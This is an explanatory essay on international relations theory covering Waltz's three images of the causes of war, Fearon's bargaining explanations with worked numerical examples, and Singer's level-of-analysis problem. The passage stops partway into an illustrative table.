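# Waltz's Three Images and the Level-of-Analysis Problem in Explaining War

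## What are the three images, and why does Waltz find the first two insufficient?

In *Man, the State, and War*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) sorted theories about the major causes of war into three "images". He drew on Western political thinkers from Plato to his own contemporaries, whose answers contradicted one another. The first image locates the causes in human beings, the second in the internal make-up of separate states, and the third in the system that states form together. In 1961 J. David Singer, another American political scientist, asked a related question about what a scholar gains and loses by explaining events at one level, such as the state, when the whole system is also available. Scholars call this the level-of-analysis problem.

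Waltz uses the word "image" to mean a view of international relations defined by where it places the main causes of war. People who hold the same image may disagree about everything else, including whether anyone can end war. A state is a territory and its people under one government that answers to no higher one. Anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can settle their disputes and enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. For example, Europe's great powers lived in anarchy between 1871 and 1914 but fought no wars against one another.

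Waltz's three-image scheme began as an aid to memory. In 1951 he was a graduate student at Columbia University, reading quickly through the literature on power in international relations for an oral examination, and he could not see why authors on the same subject reached opposite conclusions. In a 2001 preface, he recalls writing the three headings on a sheet of paper in the university library. His department let him write a dissertation on them, although its senior members wrote to him that they did not understand what he proposed to do. He finished the dissertation in 1954 and published it as a book in 1959. The book's chapters alternate between presenting an image through the philosophers who held it and tracing that image in modern social science or politics.

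### Diagnosis and remedy

Sorting the causes of war matters for policy because every attempt to prevent war rests on some idea, however vague, of what causes it. A reformer who blames human wickedness wastes effort by rewriting constitutions, while one who blames the lack of a world government gains little by converting individuals. Waltz compares choosing a remedy that doesn't match the cause to removing the appendix of a patient with infected tonsils.

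Waltz therefore asks four questions about any proposal for peace. Can anyone carry it out, and how? Does it address the cause its author named? Is the image behind it adequate, or did the author choose the most spectacular cause, or the one that looks easiest to change, and ignore others that matter as much? How would the proposal affect other goals? He adds the fourth question because even peaceful people want things besides peace. Someone who believes that a world state would abolish war may still reject it for fear of a world tyranny.

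Waltz thinks facts alone cannot show which image is right. During the First World War, most English liberals held that Germany's militarist and authoritarian government had sought the war. The liberal writer G. Lowes Dickinson looked at the same events and blamed the international system, which he thought often forced leaders to act with little regard for ordinary morality. More documents would not have settled the disagreement, because each side chose and interpreted its evidence through the image it already held. Waltz therefore mostly examines assumptions and asks what difference each one makes. This method can show that a remedy does not follow from its diagnosis, but it cannot measure how much war a given cause accounts for.

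### The first image: people

According to the first image, wars come from human selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity, and other causes are secondary. Optimists who hold this view think people, or at least their behaviour, can change. The English pacifist Beverley Nichols wrote in the 1930s that war would vanish in a generation if Norman Angell, famous for arguing that war does not pay, could dictate the world's education. The philosopher William James thought the human urge to fight was too old to suppress, so he proposed diverting it by drafting young people to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes.

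The pessimists accept the diagnosis but deny that there is a cure. St. Augustine held that original sin left both reason and will defective, and that the same misplaced loves lead men to quarrel, rob, murder and wage war. Spinoza reached a similar conclusion in the seventeenth century without theology. He argued that every human act aims at self-preservation, and that reason would show each man that he preserves himself best by exchanging help with others, so perfectly rational men would need no government. But actual men follow their passions, and so do states. Each state must stay on guard because passion may at any moment blind another to its true interest. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, located the evil in the pride of man, a finite creature who wants absolute security and mistakes himself for a god. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known "realist" scholar of international politics,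 wrote of an ineradicable lust for power.

Pessimism in this sense is the belief that the flaw is permanent. A pessimist can still do much about war, and may have more hope than an optimist of postponing an imminent one, for instance by balancing power against power.

Waltz's objection starts from the idea that people look for causes to explain differences. If men always fought, or never did, nobody would ask why. The pessimists hold that human nature is fixed, but Europe was at peace in 1910 and at war in 1914. A fixed human nature "caused" the peace as much as the war, so the difference must come from something that changed between those years. Waltz tells of a runner who, asked why he had lost, replied that he ran too slowly. The answer is true but of no use to a trainer, while questions about the runner's shoes, sleep and pacing might help him next time.

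Evidence about human nature is also inconclusive. One can cite murders and thefts as evidence that people are bad, or charity and self-sacrifice as evidence that they are good. If human nature can produce both, it is compatible with any outcome. Waltz takes this point from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that psychological factors are too general to explain why one social form arises rather than another.

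Waltz also finds that the pessimists turn to other causes when they give practical advice. Augustine and Spinoza both grant that the same men behave far better under a government than without one. Niebuhr calls sin the primary cause and economic and political conditions secondary, but gives most of his political attention to the secondary ones. Morgenthau names two roots of conflict, the lust for power and competition for scarce goods where no arbiter exists. The second would produce a struggle even among people with no lust for power.

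The argument from 1910 and 1914 shows that a constant cannot explain the timing of a war, but not that the constant is irrelevant. Waltz accepts that without human nature as it is there would be no wars, and no Sunday schools either. The argument also does not apply to the optimists, who think human nature, or its expression, can vary. Waltz replies to them that anyone who wants to change people must first explain which social and political arrangements would change them, and so must leave the first image. He later has to deal with the same objection to his own view, because anarchy was also the same in 1910 and 1914. He can keep anarchy as a cause only by separating what permits wars from what sets them off.

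Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, dispute the premise that human nature is constant. They argue that a few people are wholly aggressive or vainglorious, a few are generous and restrained, and most are a mixture. A sound first-image analysis would examine how these traits are distributed in a population and what happens when someone with an extreme set of them comes to power. Their main example is Hitler. Most Germans hated the Treaty of Versailles and wanted lost territory back, but few would risk another great war for it. When Hitler mobilised against Czechoslovakia in September 1938, crowds in Berlin turned their backs on the marching troops. Britain and France would probably have accepted even the return of the Polish corridor, so Germany could have made the moderate gains most Germans wanted without a general war. But Hitler attacked France in 1940 against the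 advice of the senior army leadership, and the Soviet Union in 1941 when his generals wanted to defeat Britain first.

Byman and Pollack admit that they picked this case because it supports the importance of one man so well. They chose "easy" cases to generate hypotheses, not to test them. They also concede that their list of aggressive rulers who went to war, from Louis XIV to Mussolini, may mislead, because equally aggressive rulers who stayed at peace may not be remembered as aggressive. Within the year, Parasiliti (2001), in *The First Image Revisited*, disputed their call for more attention to leaders' personalities.

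Differences among leaders do not explain Waltz's own example, in which war broke out in 1914 but not in 1910. Wilhelm II of Germany, Nicholas II of Russia and Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary reigned in both years. Their personalities may have made war more likely, but something else has to explain the timing.

Researchers who want to get beyond hand-picked cases need changes of ruler that are unrelated to the state of the world, which hereditary monarchy provides. Dube and Harish (2020), in *Queens*, asked whether European states from the fifteenth to the twentieth century were more peaceful under queens. Simply comparing queens with kings might mislead, because a court might be more willing to accept a woman in quiet times, or in desperate ones. They therefore used two accidents of birth as statistical instruments, the sex of the previous monarchs' firstborn child and whether those monarchs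 had a sister. Both affect the chance that a woman inherits. If neither affects war in any other way, then differences in war that follow these accidents reflect the ruler rather than the circumstances.

States under queens went to war more than states under kings. Unmarried queens were more likely than unmarried kings to be attacked, while married queens were more likely than married kings to attack. Dube and Harish suggest that queens more readily enlisted their spouses to help them rule. The identity of the ruler therefore mattered, which supports Byman and Pollack. But the pattern depends on how other rulers responded to an unmarried queen and how married couples divided the work of governing, so it does not look like a simple difference in temperament.

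Two further studies of monarchs point the same way. *A Network of Thrones*, which covers Europe from 1495 to 1918, finds that substantially more frequent and longer wars followed when a relative shared by two rulers died of non-political causes. These deaths changed the tie between the rulers but not the character of either. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2020), in *History's Masters*, found that the ability of European monarchs affected how well their states performed when little constrained their power, but made no difference when a parliament checked them. The study measures state performance in general, not war alone, and hereditary monarchs are an imperfect guide to elected leaders. Even so, the result suggests that how much the first image explains depends on a state's institutions, which belong to the second. Hitler could overrule his generals because he had first destroyed or subdued every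 institution that might have stopped him.

### The second image: states

The second image puts the main causes of war in the political, economic or social make-up of states. Its negative form is the view that internal defects drive states to fight. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, advised rulers that a common enemy was the best protection against civil war. In 1861 the American secretary of state, William Seward, urged Lincoln to adopt a vigorous foreign policy, possibly including war with Spain and France, to hold the country together. Waltz gives most of his attention to the positive form, the view that reforming states will reduce or end war.

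The reformers disagreed about what a good state is. Marx defined it by who owns the means of production, Kant by a republican constitution grounded in right, and Woodrow Wilson by national self-determination and democracy. Liberals gave the clearest account of how a good state would prevent war. They argued that war doesn't benefit a nation as a whole, because trade brings the same goods without the expense of conquest, but that it does benefit rulers, who gain taxes, offices and control over their subjects. If the people who fight and pay for wars made the decision, they would refuse. Richard Cobden, the British campaigner for free trade, said at Leeds in 1849 that the danger of war came from the despotisms of Russia and Austria, and that where the people governed themselves, as in England, France or America, they would check a government that wanted to fight. Within five years England was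 at war with Russia, though nobody had attacked England. Cobden opposed the war, and in 1857 he lost his seat in Parliament.

Cobden would wait for trade, education and example to make bad states good. Wilson, like the Italian nationalist Mazzini before him, would use force. Waltz thinks that waiting leaves peaceful states at the mercy of states that do not wait, and that using force turns limited wars into crusades, since each side can claim to be freeing the world.

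Waltz's main objection to the second image is that even if bad states cause war, it does not follow that good states would keep the peace. Similarly, drunk drivers cause accidents, but sober drivers could still collide on a road without rules. The inference would hold only if all the causes of war lay inside states. If some lie in the relations between states, good states can still go to war.

Waltz uses the conduct of Europe's socialists in 1914 as an extended illustration. Their parties belonged to the Second International, a federation that had resolved in 1907 and again in 1910 that workers and their deputies should do all they could to prevent war when it threatened. The largest member was the German party, with more than four million votes and nearly a third of the seats in the Reichstag. On 4 August 1914 it voted unanimously to fund the war, news that Lenin at first thought was a lie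 by the capitalist press.

The resolutions had allowed for wars of defence, and the great majority of socialists in Germany, France and England each decided that their own country was defending itself. The French feared that their German comrades could not restrain the German army, while the Germans feared that if they did, Russia would conquer a Germany disarmed by its own workers. They also had domestic reasons, since a party that stood aside would get no credit for a victory and would be blamed for a defeat. Karl Kautsky, a leading Marxist theorist, had proposed in 1907 to judge each war by the interest of the international working class. In the autumn of 1914 he conceded that this gave no objective guide, and that every people had a pressing interest in keeping the enemy from crossing its frontier.

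A defender of the second image can fairly say that no socialist party governed any of the great powers in 1914, so the episode cannot show how socialist states would behave. It does test the narrower belief that a shared doctrine produces shared interests. That belief failed under the first serious pressure because each party had to guess what the others would do, and a wrong guess was dangerous. Waltz adds that communist states did no better once they existed, and cites the split between Tito's Yugoslavia and Stalin's Soviet Union.

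Liberals such as Cobden wanted states to take their quarrels to arbitration as individuals take theirs to court. Waltz replies that courts work because a government can compel people to use them; few defendants would go to jail unless forced. States have no such power above them, so every state would have to keep faith voluntarily every time. In the 2001 preface, Waltz says that peace in anarchy would require the "uniform and enduring perfection" of all states. Perfection would have to be uniform because one bad neighbour is enough to make the others arm, and enduring because a state has to worry about what its neighbour may become.

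The strongest evidence against this demand for perfection is the record of democracies with one another. The modern claim, which scholars call the democratic peace, is that democracies hardly ever fight each other. This is more modest than Cobden's claim. Michael Doyle, the American political scientist who revived Kant's argument in the 1980s, accepted that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other states. Jack Levy, a specialist on the causes of war, called the absence of war between democracies "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in the study of international relations. The United States, Western Europe and Japan are not perfect states, but *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace* (Jervis, 2004) describes them as a security community, a group of countries among which war is unthinkable.

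In his preface, Waltz calls the democratic peace a thesis or "purported fact", not a theory, because a correlation still needs an explanation. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives a fuller answer, beginning with how democracy is defined. Some American scholars had admired imperial Germany as a model of modern democracy, with wide suffrage, competitive parties and a free press. After August 1914, the French, the British and the Americans decided that it was not the right kind of democracy. If going to war disqualifies a country as a democracy, no evidence could count against the thesis. Waltz also disputes that democracy causes the peace. Following the political scientist Christopher Layne, he argues that Britain and France avoided war in 1898 over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile, because both feared Germany. Another scholar, John Mueller, has suggested that other conditions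 produce both democracy and peace. Jervis's group shows how hard it is to separate the effects of democracy from those of other conditions, since its members are also the most developed states.

The complaint about definitions damages the claim that democracies never fight each other much more than the claim that they seldom do, and Waltz himself accepts that "democracies rarely fight democracies". This somewhat weakens his 1959 argument, because if imperfect states have kept the peace with one another for generations, peace between states does not require them to be perfect, whatever the reason for it. The cause is still disputed, and counting wars cannot settle it, because democracies have often shared prosperity, alliances and enemies as well as a form of government.

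Finally, Waltz argues that a state cannot know whether today's democracy will be one tomorrow, and he points to the short life of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended with Hitler. He calls the good internal order of states "a brittle basis of peace". He also doubts that more democracies must mean fewer wars. Democracies sometimes decide to secure peace by defeating other kinds of state and remaking them, so the spread of democracy could prevent some wars and cause others.

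## Does the absence of world government explain war?

If good states can still fight one another, part of the cause must lie in the situation they share. This is the third image, which Waltz builds from the writings of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher. Rousseau thought that people come into conflict, whatever their characters, because they depend on one another and have no judge. They can come into conflict even when they agree. When asked what differences lay behind his constant wars with Charles V, Francis I of France supposedly replied that there were none, because they both wanted Italy.

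### The stag hunt

Rousseau imagines five hungry men who meet and can barely speak to one another. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each man, so they agree to trap one together. A hare would also satisfy any one of them, so when a hare comes within reach, one man grabs it and the stag escapes.

Spinoza would have said that passion overcame the man's reason, but Waltz thinks this misses half the problem. The man can reason that he gains in the long run if the group learns that its members can rely on each other. But he can also reason that if he lets the hare go, the next man may chase it, leaving him with nothing. He can safely keep to the plan only if all five see their interest in the same way, agree at once on how to handle any surprise, and can count completely on one another.

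An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from Waltz, shows how much trust the stag hunt requires. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3 to each man, a hare 2 and an empty stomach 0. A man who stays gets his 3 only if all four others stay too. If each of them stays with probability q, independently of the rest, staying is worth 3q⁴ on average. This is better than the hare only if 3q⁴ > 2, so q must exceed about 0.904. With a single partner, the condition is 3q > 2, so q must exceed only about 0.67. A reasonable man may therefore take the hare because he slightly doubts each of the others, and the same doubt matters more in a larger group. If the men fully trust one another, however, staying is the best choice for each.

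Waltz finds a similar pattern in trade. A country can sometimes enrich itself with a tariff. Its neighbour can then recover part of the resulting loss by retaliating, but each round reduces their combined wealth. Inside a state, a government can stop such contests. Teamsters who hauled oil in Pennsylvania fought a series of small wars against the first pipelines, which threatened their jobs, but they had no territory and few weapons, and they belonged to a larger society that could impose a decision. Waltz thinks even an arbitrary decision is usually far better than a fight, but in disputes between states there is usually no decision.

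Broken agreements and tariffs are far from war, and Waltz admits that "no automatic harmony" among states does not obviously imply that war is inevitable. He connects the two through the possibility of force. A man attacked by thieves on a town's main street can hope that the police will help him, but a state has to protect itself, so it must watch what other states could do to it. Hiero, the king of Syracuse in the third century BC, was an ally of Rome and had no quarrel with it, yet he sent help to its enemy Carthage once Rome had won too much. He did not want any power to grow so strong that nobody could dispute with it.

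### What permits war and what sets it off

Anarchy permits war but does not give any state a reason to attack. Waltz explains this kind of cause by comparing war with bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make him rob a bank, but if banks were easier to rob, such wishes would lead to many more robberies. The robber's greed and boldness are efficient causes, the immediate reasons for the crime. Weak law enforcement is a permissive cause, a condition that lets those reasons end in a robbery. Anarchy is a permissive cause of war in the same way. Waltz argues that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". Why one state attacks another depends on efficient causes from the first two images, such as its location, power, government and history, and the people who make its policy.

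Anarchy can also produce efficient causes of war, because it gives states reason to fear one another. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989), Waltz describes the "security dilemma", a term he takes from the political scientist John Herz. A state that arms for its own defence looks threatening to others, who then arm too, confirming that the first state had reason to worry. In 1891 the French general Boisdeffre told the Russian tsar, who agreed, that letting a neighbour mobilise a million men on the border without doing the same was like keeping one's pistol in one's pocket while the neighbour held a loaded gun to one's forehead.

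Waltz changed his account of how much ambition this spiral requires. In 1959, he wrote that if all states wanted only to survive, none would need an army, but that once some gave the impression of wanting more, the others had to arm. By 1989 he held that a state of war exists even if every state seeks only its own safety. The international relations scholar Randall Schweller objects that this would be "a world of all cops and no robbers". Pechlivanis (2012) quotes the phrase against Waltz in *Anarchy and War*. Schweller is right that some state has to fear an aggressor. But in Waltz's 1959 version, the impression of ambition is enough, and governments can count a neighbour's tanks much more easily than they can judge its intentions.

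The efficient and permissive causes of war are most closely linked in preventive war. State A may attack state B now because it fears it will be too weak to do so in ten years. A's fear is the efficient cause, and Waltz argues that it comes from the permissive cause, the absence of a world government, since A would have much less to fear if a higher authority restrained B. After 1945, for example, some Americans wanted to use the atomic bomb before a likely opponent could build one.

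Waltz argues that under anarchy, a state that becomes more peaceful may tempt others into aggression, whereas it could at worst do no harm if only people and states caused war. His example is Hitler, who grew more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace. Strength can be just as dangerous if it frightens a rival into attacking first. Waltz therefore says nobody can tell in the abstract whether a country that wants peace should arm, disarm, compromise or stand firm. This is sensible advice to a statesman, but it makes the theory hard to test, because wars that follow either weakness or strength are consistent with it.

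### The case for a world government

If anarchy permits war, the obvious remedy is a government above states. Rousseau wanted a federation that would include all the important powers of Europe, have a legislature and enough force to make any member obey, and forbid members to leave. Waltz calls the remedy "unassailable in logic" but "unattainable in practice".

A world federation might have to wage war on a disobedient member to enforce its law. The more a society's members differ, the more force it takes to hold them together, and the members of a world state would differ a great deal. People might die in the attempt to unite, or unite and live under a tyranny worse than death. States also need a government less than individuals do. As Spinoza observed, every man must sleep and grow old, so nobody can guard himself alone, while a state can. Anarchy among states has often led to monstrous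 behaviour, but it has not yet made life impossible. Robert Maynard Hutchins, an American advocate of world government, argued that it was "necessary and therefore possible". Waltz answers that proving that an institution is needed does not create it.

The third image thus leaves Waltz with no practical cure for war, and it does not replace the other two. He concludes that the third image describes the framework of world politics, while the first two describe the forces at work within it. In his view, explaining a state's policy requires the first two images, but judging how important those forces are or predicting their results also requires the third.

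### Is anarchy too constant to explain war?

Waltz's objection to the first image seems to count against the third as well, because anarchy changed no more than human nature did between 1910 and 1914. Waltz concedes that the third image alone cannot explain why any country mobilised. He claims only that it explains why wars keep happening, a claim he repeats in 1989. The explanation of any one war lies in the situations, characters and dealings of the states that fight it.

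This reply works, but it also defends Augustine's explanation of war by human nature. Human nature has been present at every war too, so if a constant can explain recurrence, Waltz's test does not rule it out. Hidemi Suganami, a scholar of the causes of war, made this point in a 1996 book. He argued that if the lack of anything to prevent war counts as a permissive cause when it occurs in the international system, a similar lack in "the make-up of man" must count as well. Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures?*, finds that Waltz later reversed his own test. In 1959, Waltz argued that people and states could not explain why war comes and goes, because they are constant. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that they could not explain why war always returns, because they vary. Rolf calls this a fatal contradiction.

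The charge is fair if both arguments concern the same thing. One can partly defend Waltz by saying that the first argument concerned a fixed human nature and the second the varied characters of states. Even so, the result depends on what one is trying to explain. Neither human nature nor anarchy can explain why war broke out in 1914 and not in 1910, though both remain possible explanations for why wars recur.

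Comparing disputes within states to disputes between them does support anarchy as an explanation of war. Disputes between citizens of a well-governed state rarely end in battle, while disputes between states sometimes do. Although anarchy among states is constant over time, it is absent within a well-governed state, so it can explain this difference. Human nature cannot, because it is much the same in both settings.

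In *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), Suganami finds several conceptual and logical errors in Waltz's argument for the third-image conclusion, and traces them partly to the difficulty of combining three rival estimates of the main cause into one picture. Pechlivanis reports that one of these errors concerns the claim that wars occur because nothing prevents them. The lack of some "anti-war device" could be the permissive cause of war only if the device would make war impossible, and no such device could exist. Pechlivanis adds that civil wars break out under governments, so a world state might not end war.

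Waltz expected civil wars under an ineffective world government, so he was wrong to write as if a government above states would by itself prevent war. But his comparison with bank robbery supports a weaker claim, which Suganami's objection does not refute. Robbery still happens where police are effective, but there is less of it. Similarly, anarchy can make war more likely without being the only condition that allows it, though only evidence can show how much more likely.

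### Why don't rivals strike a bargain?

Even the weaker claim, that anarchy permits war, does not explain why states fight instead of settling. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides suffer losses in a war whoever wins, so they would do better to agree in advance on the outcome they expect. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, which state A would win in a war with probability 0.8, and each side's losses from fighting would be worth 0.1. A can expect 0.7 from fighting and B can expect 0.1, so any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than war. Anarchy does not obviously prevent them from agreeing to such a division.

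Fearon thinks the stag hunt does not explain war. If each hunter would stay as long as the others did, the hunters could talk to one another, and he finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to do so. This is a fair criticism of Rousseau's story, in which the hunters can barely speak. It is weaker when trust is low or when many parties must all keep their word.

Fearon finds two main ways in which rational states could miss a deal that both prefer to war. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reason to bluff about them. This problem does not come from anarchy itself. The second is a commitment problem, in which one state will later have reason to break the deal and nobody can enforce it. Fearon thinks anarchy matters because of this second problem.

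His main example is preventive war. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, states A and B compete for a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If A fights today, it wins with probability 0.8, and the winner takes both prizes. But B is growing stronger, so A would win a war tomorrow with probability only 0.2. Each war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

Fighting today gives A 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5, and gives B 0.3. To avoid war today, B can offer A at most all of today's prize. Tomorrow B could get 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, by fighting, so it will not accept less, and A can keep at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks. Both would be better off than in a war today if B promised A all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's and kept its word. But B would not keep this promise, because tomorrow it would get 0.4 by doing so and could expect 0.7 by fighting.

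| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A fights today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The best peace for A that B would keep | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| A division that someone could enforce | 1.6 | 0.4 |

In this example, neither side misunderstands the other or is greedy for its own sake, and A need not even expect B to attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would be tempted to do so. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

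Fearon's account also explains why anarchy, which is constant, can lead to war at some times and not others. In the example, if A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5 instead of 0.2, A could keep up to 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, so peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to A and would be better than war. Anarchy would be the same in both cases, and only the speed of the shift in power would differ. Sometimes the rising state can also slow the shift by giving up some of what is making it stronger. Fearon thinks this may explain why powers that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

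A large advantage to striking first can also create a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whichever of two states struck first would win a prize worth 1 with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. Each state would then need at least 0.6 of the prize to hold back, and together these shares exceed the whole prize. Fearon doubts that matters are often so extreme. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who held strong views about the value of attacking first, had already lived at peace with the same weapons.

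These mechanisms do not predict individual wars. Russia was growing stronger in 1910 as well, but the First World War did not begin until 1914. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### How Waltz changed the theory

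*Theory of International Politics* turned the third image into a full theory, which scholars call neorealism or structural realism. According to Craig (2025), *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, Waltz now assumed that states seek to survive. Anarchy then pushes them to balance against threatening rivals by forming alliances or building up their own forces, much as a market pushes firms towards strategies that keep them in business.

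In a 1989 essay, Waltz describes the structure of the international system by its anarchy, which stays the same, and its number of great powers, which changes. This changing number lets him ask why wars are more frequent in some periods than in others. He argues that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several, partly because two great powers depend less on their allies. In 1914 Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, so it had to follow when its ally marched. In 1956 the United States could disown the British and French attack on Egypt because its safety did not depend on them. With several great powers, leaders may also miscalculate who will oppose them, as Hitler did. Two great powers watch each other constantly and are more likely to overreact, but Waltz considers overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation because at worst it wastes money on arms or leads to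 limited wars.

The evidence that having only two great powers makes war less likely is weak. Waltz's main case is the Cold War, when both great powers had nuclear weapons, so the long peace could have come from the weapons or from there being only two great powers. He granted in 1979 that the weapons had helped.

Waltz did not think his theory required rational states. John Mearsheimer, another structural realist, explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz relied on selection, in which the system punishes states that ignore the logic of the balance of power, as they often do. This makes the theory less vulnerable to Fearon's question about why rational states don't bargain. But if wars start when states act foolishly, much of the explanation lies with leaders and governments, and so in the first two images.

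Nuclear weapons moved Waltz further in that direction. In his 1959 book he had mocked those who predicted that dynamite or the balloon would end war, and J. David Singer wrote in a review that the book seemed to imply a third world war was inevitable. By 1990, Craig shows, Waltz thought it obvious to everyone that nuclear war was a catastrophe, and he trusted leaders in a crisis to look for a way out. Craig argues that this conflicts with the structural theory, in which war returns whatever people want. It conflicts less with the 1959 book, which mostly claims that war is always possible. In Fearon's bargaining model, too, great powers can keep the peace under anarchy if war costs enough. In the two-period example, if war costs each side more than 0.2, A and B can find a peace that B would keep without enforcement.

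## What is the level-of-analysis problem, and can findings from different levels be combined?

Waltz came to explain the long peace after 1945 by the number of great powers, by nuclear weapons and by the caution of leaders. It is not obvious how findings about such different causes fit together. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, treated this as a general problem of method. He called Waltz's book an important pioneering attempt to deal with it, but noted that Waltz considered only the causes of war, while his own question applied to any international subject, such as trade or alliances. He complained that his colleagues moved freely between individuals, social classes, nations and the whole system without noticing what changed when they did. He compared only two levels, the international system and the national state, though he granted that many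 others were available.

Waltz also called his three headings "levels of analysis" at first, until his wife persuaded him to call them images. In the 2001 preface, he says that thinking in levels easily leads people to believe they can choose whichever one seems to fit the subject and suits their fancy. The word "image" is a reminder that nobody can see international politics directly, so a theorist has to form a picture of it by leaving things out. Waltz thought a wide understanding had to include the system. Singer also rejected choosing a level on a whim, but he thought a scholar could sensibly use the system level for one study and the state level for the next.

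### Singer's three tests

Singer judges each level by how well a model built on it can describe, explain and predict. Every model distorts something, as every flat map of the earth does. The Mercator projection exaggerates distances increasingly towards the poles, and a polar projection does so towards the equator, but both are useful for some purposes. When accurate description conflicts with explanation, Singer gives priority to explanation, which he considers the main purpose of theory. Prediction is the easiest of the three. Anyone can predict that pressing the accelerator will speed up a slowly moving car, but explaining why takes much more knowledge.

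At the system level, scholars can describe the whole, including how coalitions form and dissolve and how long a distribution of power lasts, but they lose detail. They also tend to exaggerate the system's influence on states and almost have to assume that states think alike. Morgenthau, for example, assumed that all statesmen think in terms of interest defined as power. States then resemble billiard balls, whose insides do not matter. Singer thinks this approach allows scholars to establish correlations but not causes. They may find that states arm when their neighbours do, but they cannot be sure that a government armed for that reason unless they look inside it. They can still make reasonable predictions, as long as these are general.

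At the state level, a scholar can examine how states differ and how governments form their goals. This is harder, partly because the scholar must decide whether governments respond to their circumstances or to their perceptions of them. Singer notes that a man who steps out of a tenth-storey window falls whatever he thinks about gravity, but that his perception of gravity strongly affects whether he steps out. Scholars at this level also tend to exaggerate the differences between states, and then to find virtues in their own country and vices in its adversaries. Singer thought that most of the main American textbooks on international relations published since 1945 could just as well pass as studies of American foreign policy.

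He concludes that the system level gives a more comprehensive description, that the state level gives a richer one, and that they are about equally good for prediction. He prefers the state level for explanation because it lets researchers trace how governments make policy. But this advantage applies mainly to explaining policies. A historian who traces how Berlin decided on war in 1914 has explained German policy, but explaining why the decisions of several governments led to a general war also requires knowing how each decision affected the others.

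### Why findings do not simply add up

Singer uses rivalry between great powers as an example. At the system level, a scholar might propose that when two of the most powerful states are in conflict, the system tends to split into two blocs. At the state level, a scholar might propose that a powerful state in conflict with a rough equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its side. Both statements could describe the early Cold War, but testing the first requires comparing whole systems, while testing the second requires examining how powerful states treat their neighbours.

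Singer argues that researchers cannot build general knowledge by adding such statements together. Suppose each of two rivals presses ten weak neighbours to join it. If nine in ten join, 18 of the 20 weak states end up in a bloc and the system splits. If only three in ten join, 14 stay out and the system does not split. The statement about pressure is true in both cases, but the statement about blocs is true only in the first. Blocs could also form without any pressure, if frightened states asked for protection. Inferring one statement from the other therefore requires a further claim about how weak states behave. Singer calls this step between levels a "prior translation".

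His second example shows what a translation might involve. At the system level, he supposes that a system with widely spread power is more stable than one with clear coalitions. At the state level, he supposes that leaders who cannot easily sort other states into friends and foes treat them all more moderately. One can connect these claims by adding that a wide spread of power makes friends and foes harder to tell apart, and that moderate conduct by each state keeps the system stable. But both additions need their own evidence, and the second is doubtful if, as Waltz thought, moderation can encourage an aggressor.

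Singer allows scholars to use different levels in different studies, but says that "we cannot afford to shift our orientation in the midst of a study". Suppose a historian explains the First World War by the alliance system, treating all governments as alike, and then turns to the Kaiser's character because the alliances do not explain the date. The historian has then assumed both that differences between governments do not matter and that they do. A historian who can switch assumptions like this can explain any outcome after the event. In a footnote, Singer grants that one consistent model could cover both levels, though he thought nobody had yet built one.

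### The thing studied and the source of the explanation

When a scholar explains a state's behaviour by the system around it, the state is the unit of analysis and the system is the level of analysis. Yurdusev (2007), in *“Analiz Seviyesi” ve “Analiz Birimi”*, first published in English in 1993, argues that Singer treated the two as the same thing. Yurdusev defines the unit as what one studies and the level as how one studies it. Moul (1973), in *The Level of Analysis Problem Revisited*, had already noted that scholars commonly used the two terms interchangeably, though he also did so himself.

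The distinction is useful, though Yurdusev's own list of levels adds to the confusion. His levels are philosophical, theoretical and practical, and run from the general concept of power down to the policies of particular powers. Other scholars added bureaucracies or a "world system" to the older lists. By the time Onuf published *Levels* (1995), scholars had to choose a scheme of levels as well as a level.

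Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, applies the distinction to Waltz, whose images are sources of explanation, and Singer, whose levels are mainly the things a scholar wants to explain. Causes from different sources are fairly easy to combine. For example, John Oneal and Bruce Russett tried in 1999 to predict disputes between pairs of states from how democratic each pair was and how democratic the world was on average. Ray also quotes Jack Levy's comment that Singer's claim about adding statements makes sense only if the levels refer to what the scholar is explaining.

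Levy's comment fits Singer's example, since a state pressing its neighbours and a system splitting into blocs are different things to explain. It also means Waltz can use all three images to explain one war without breaking Singer's rule. He has to explain the same war throughout and show how the causes connect. Ray admits that connecting them in a coherent theory is harder than putting them into one statistical model.

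### Inferring from the whole to its members

Researchers can define their units well and still go wrong by assuming that what holds for a whole system holds for its members. Moul cites the sociologist W. S. Robinson, who warned about this inference in 1950. The table shows an invented system of 20 states in three periods.

| Period | States in alliances | States outside alliances | States at war | Allied states at war |
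|---|---|---|---|---|
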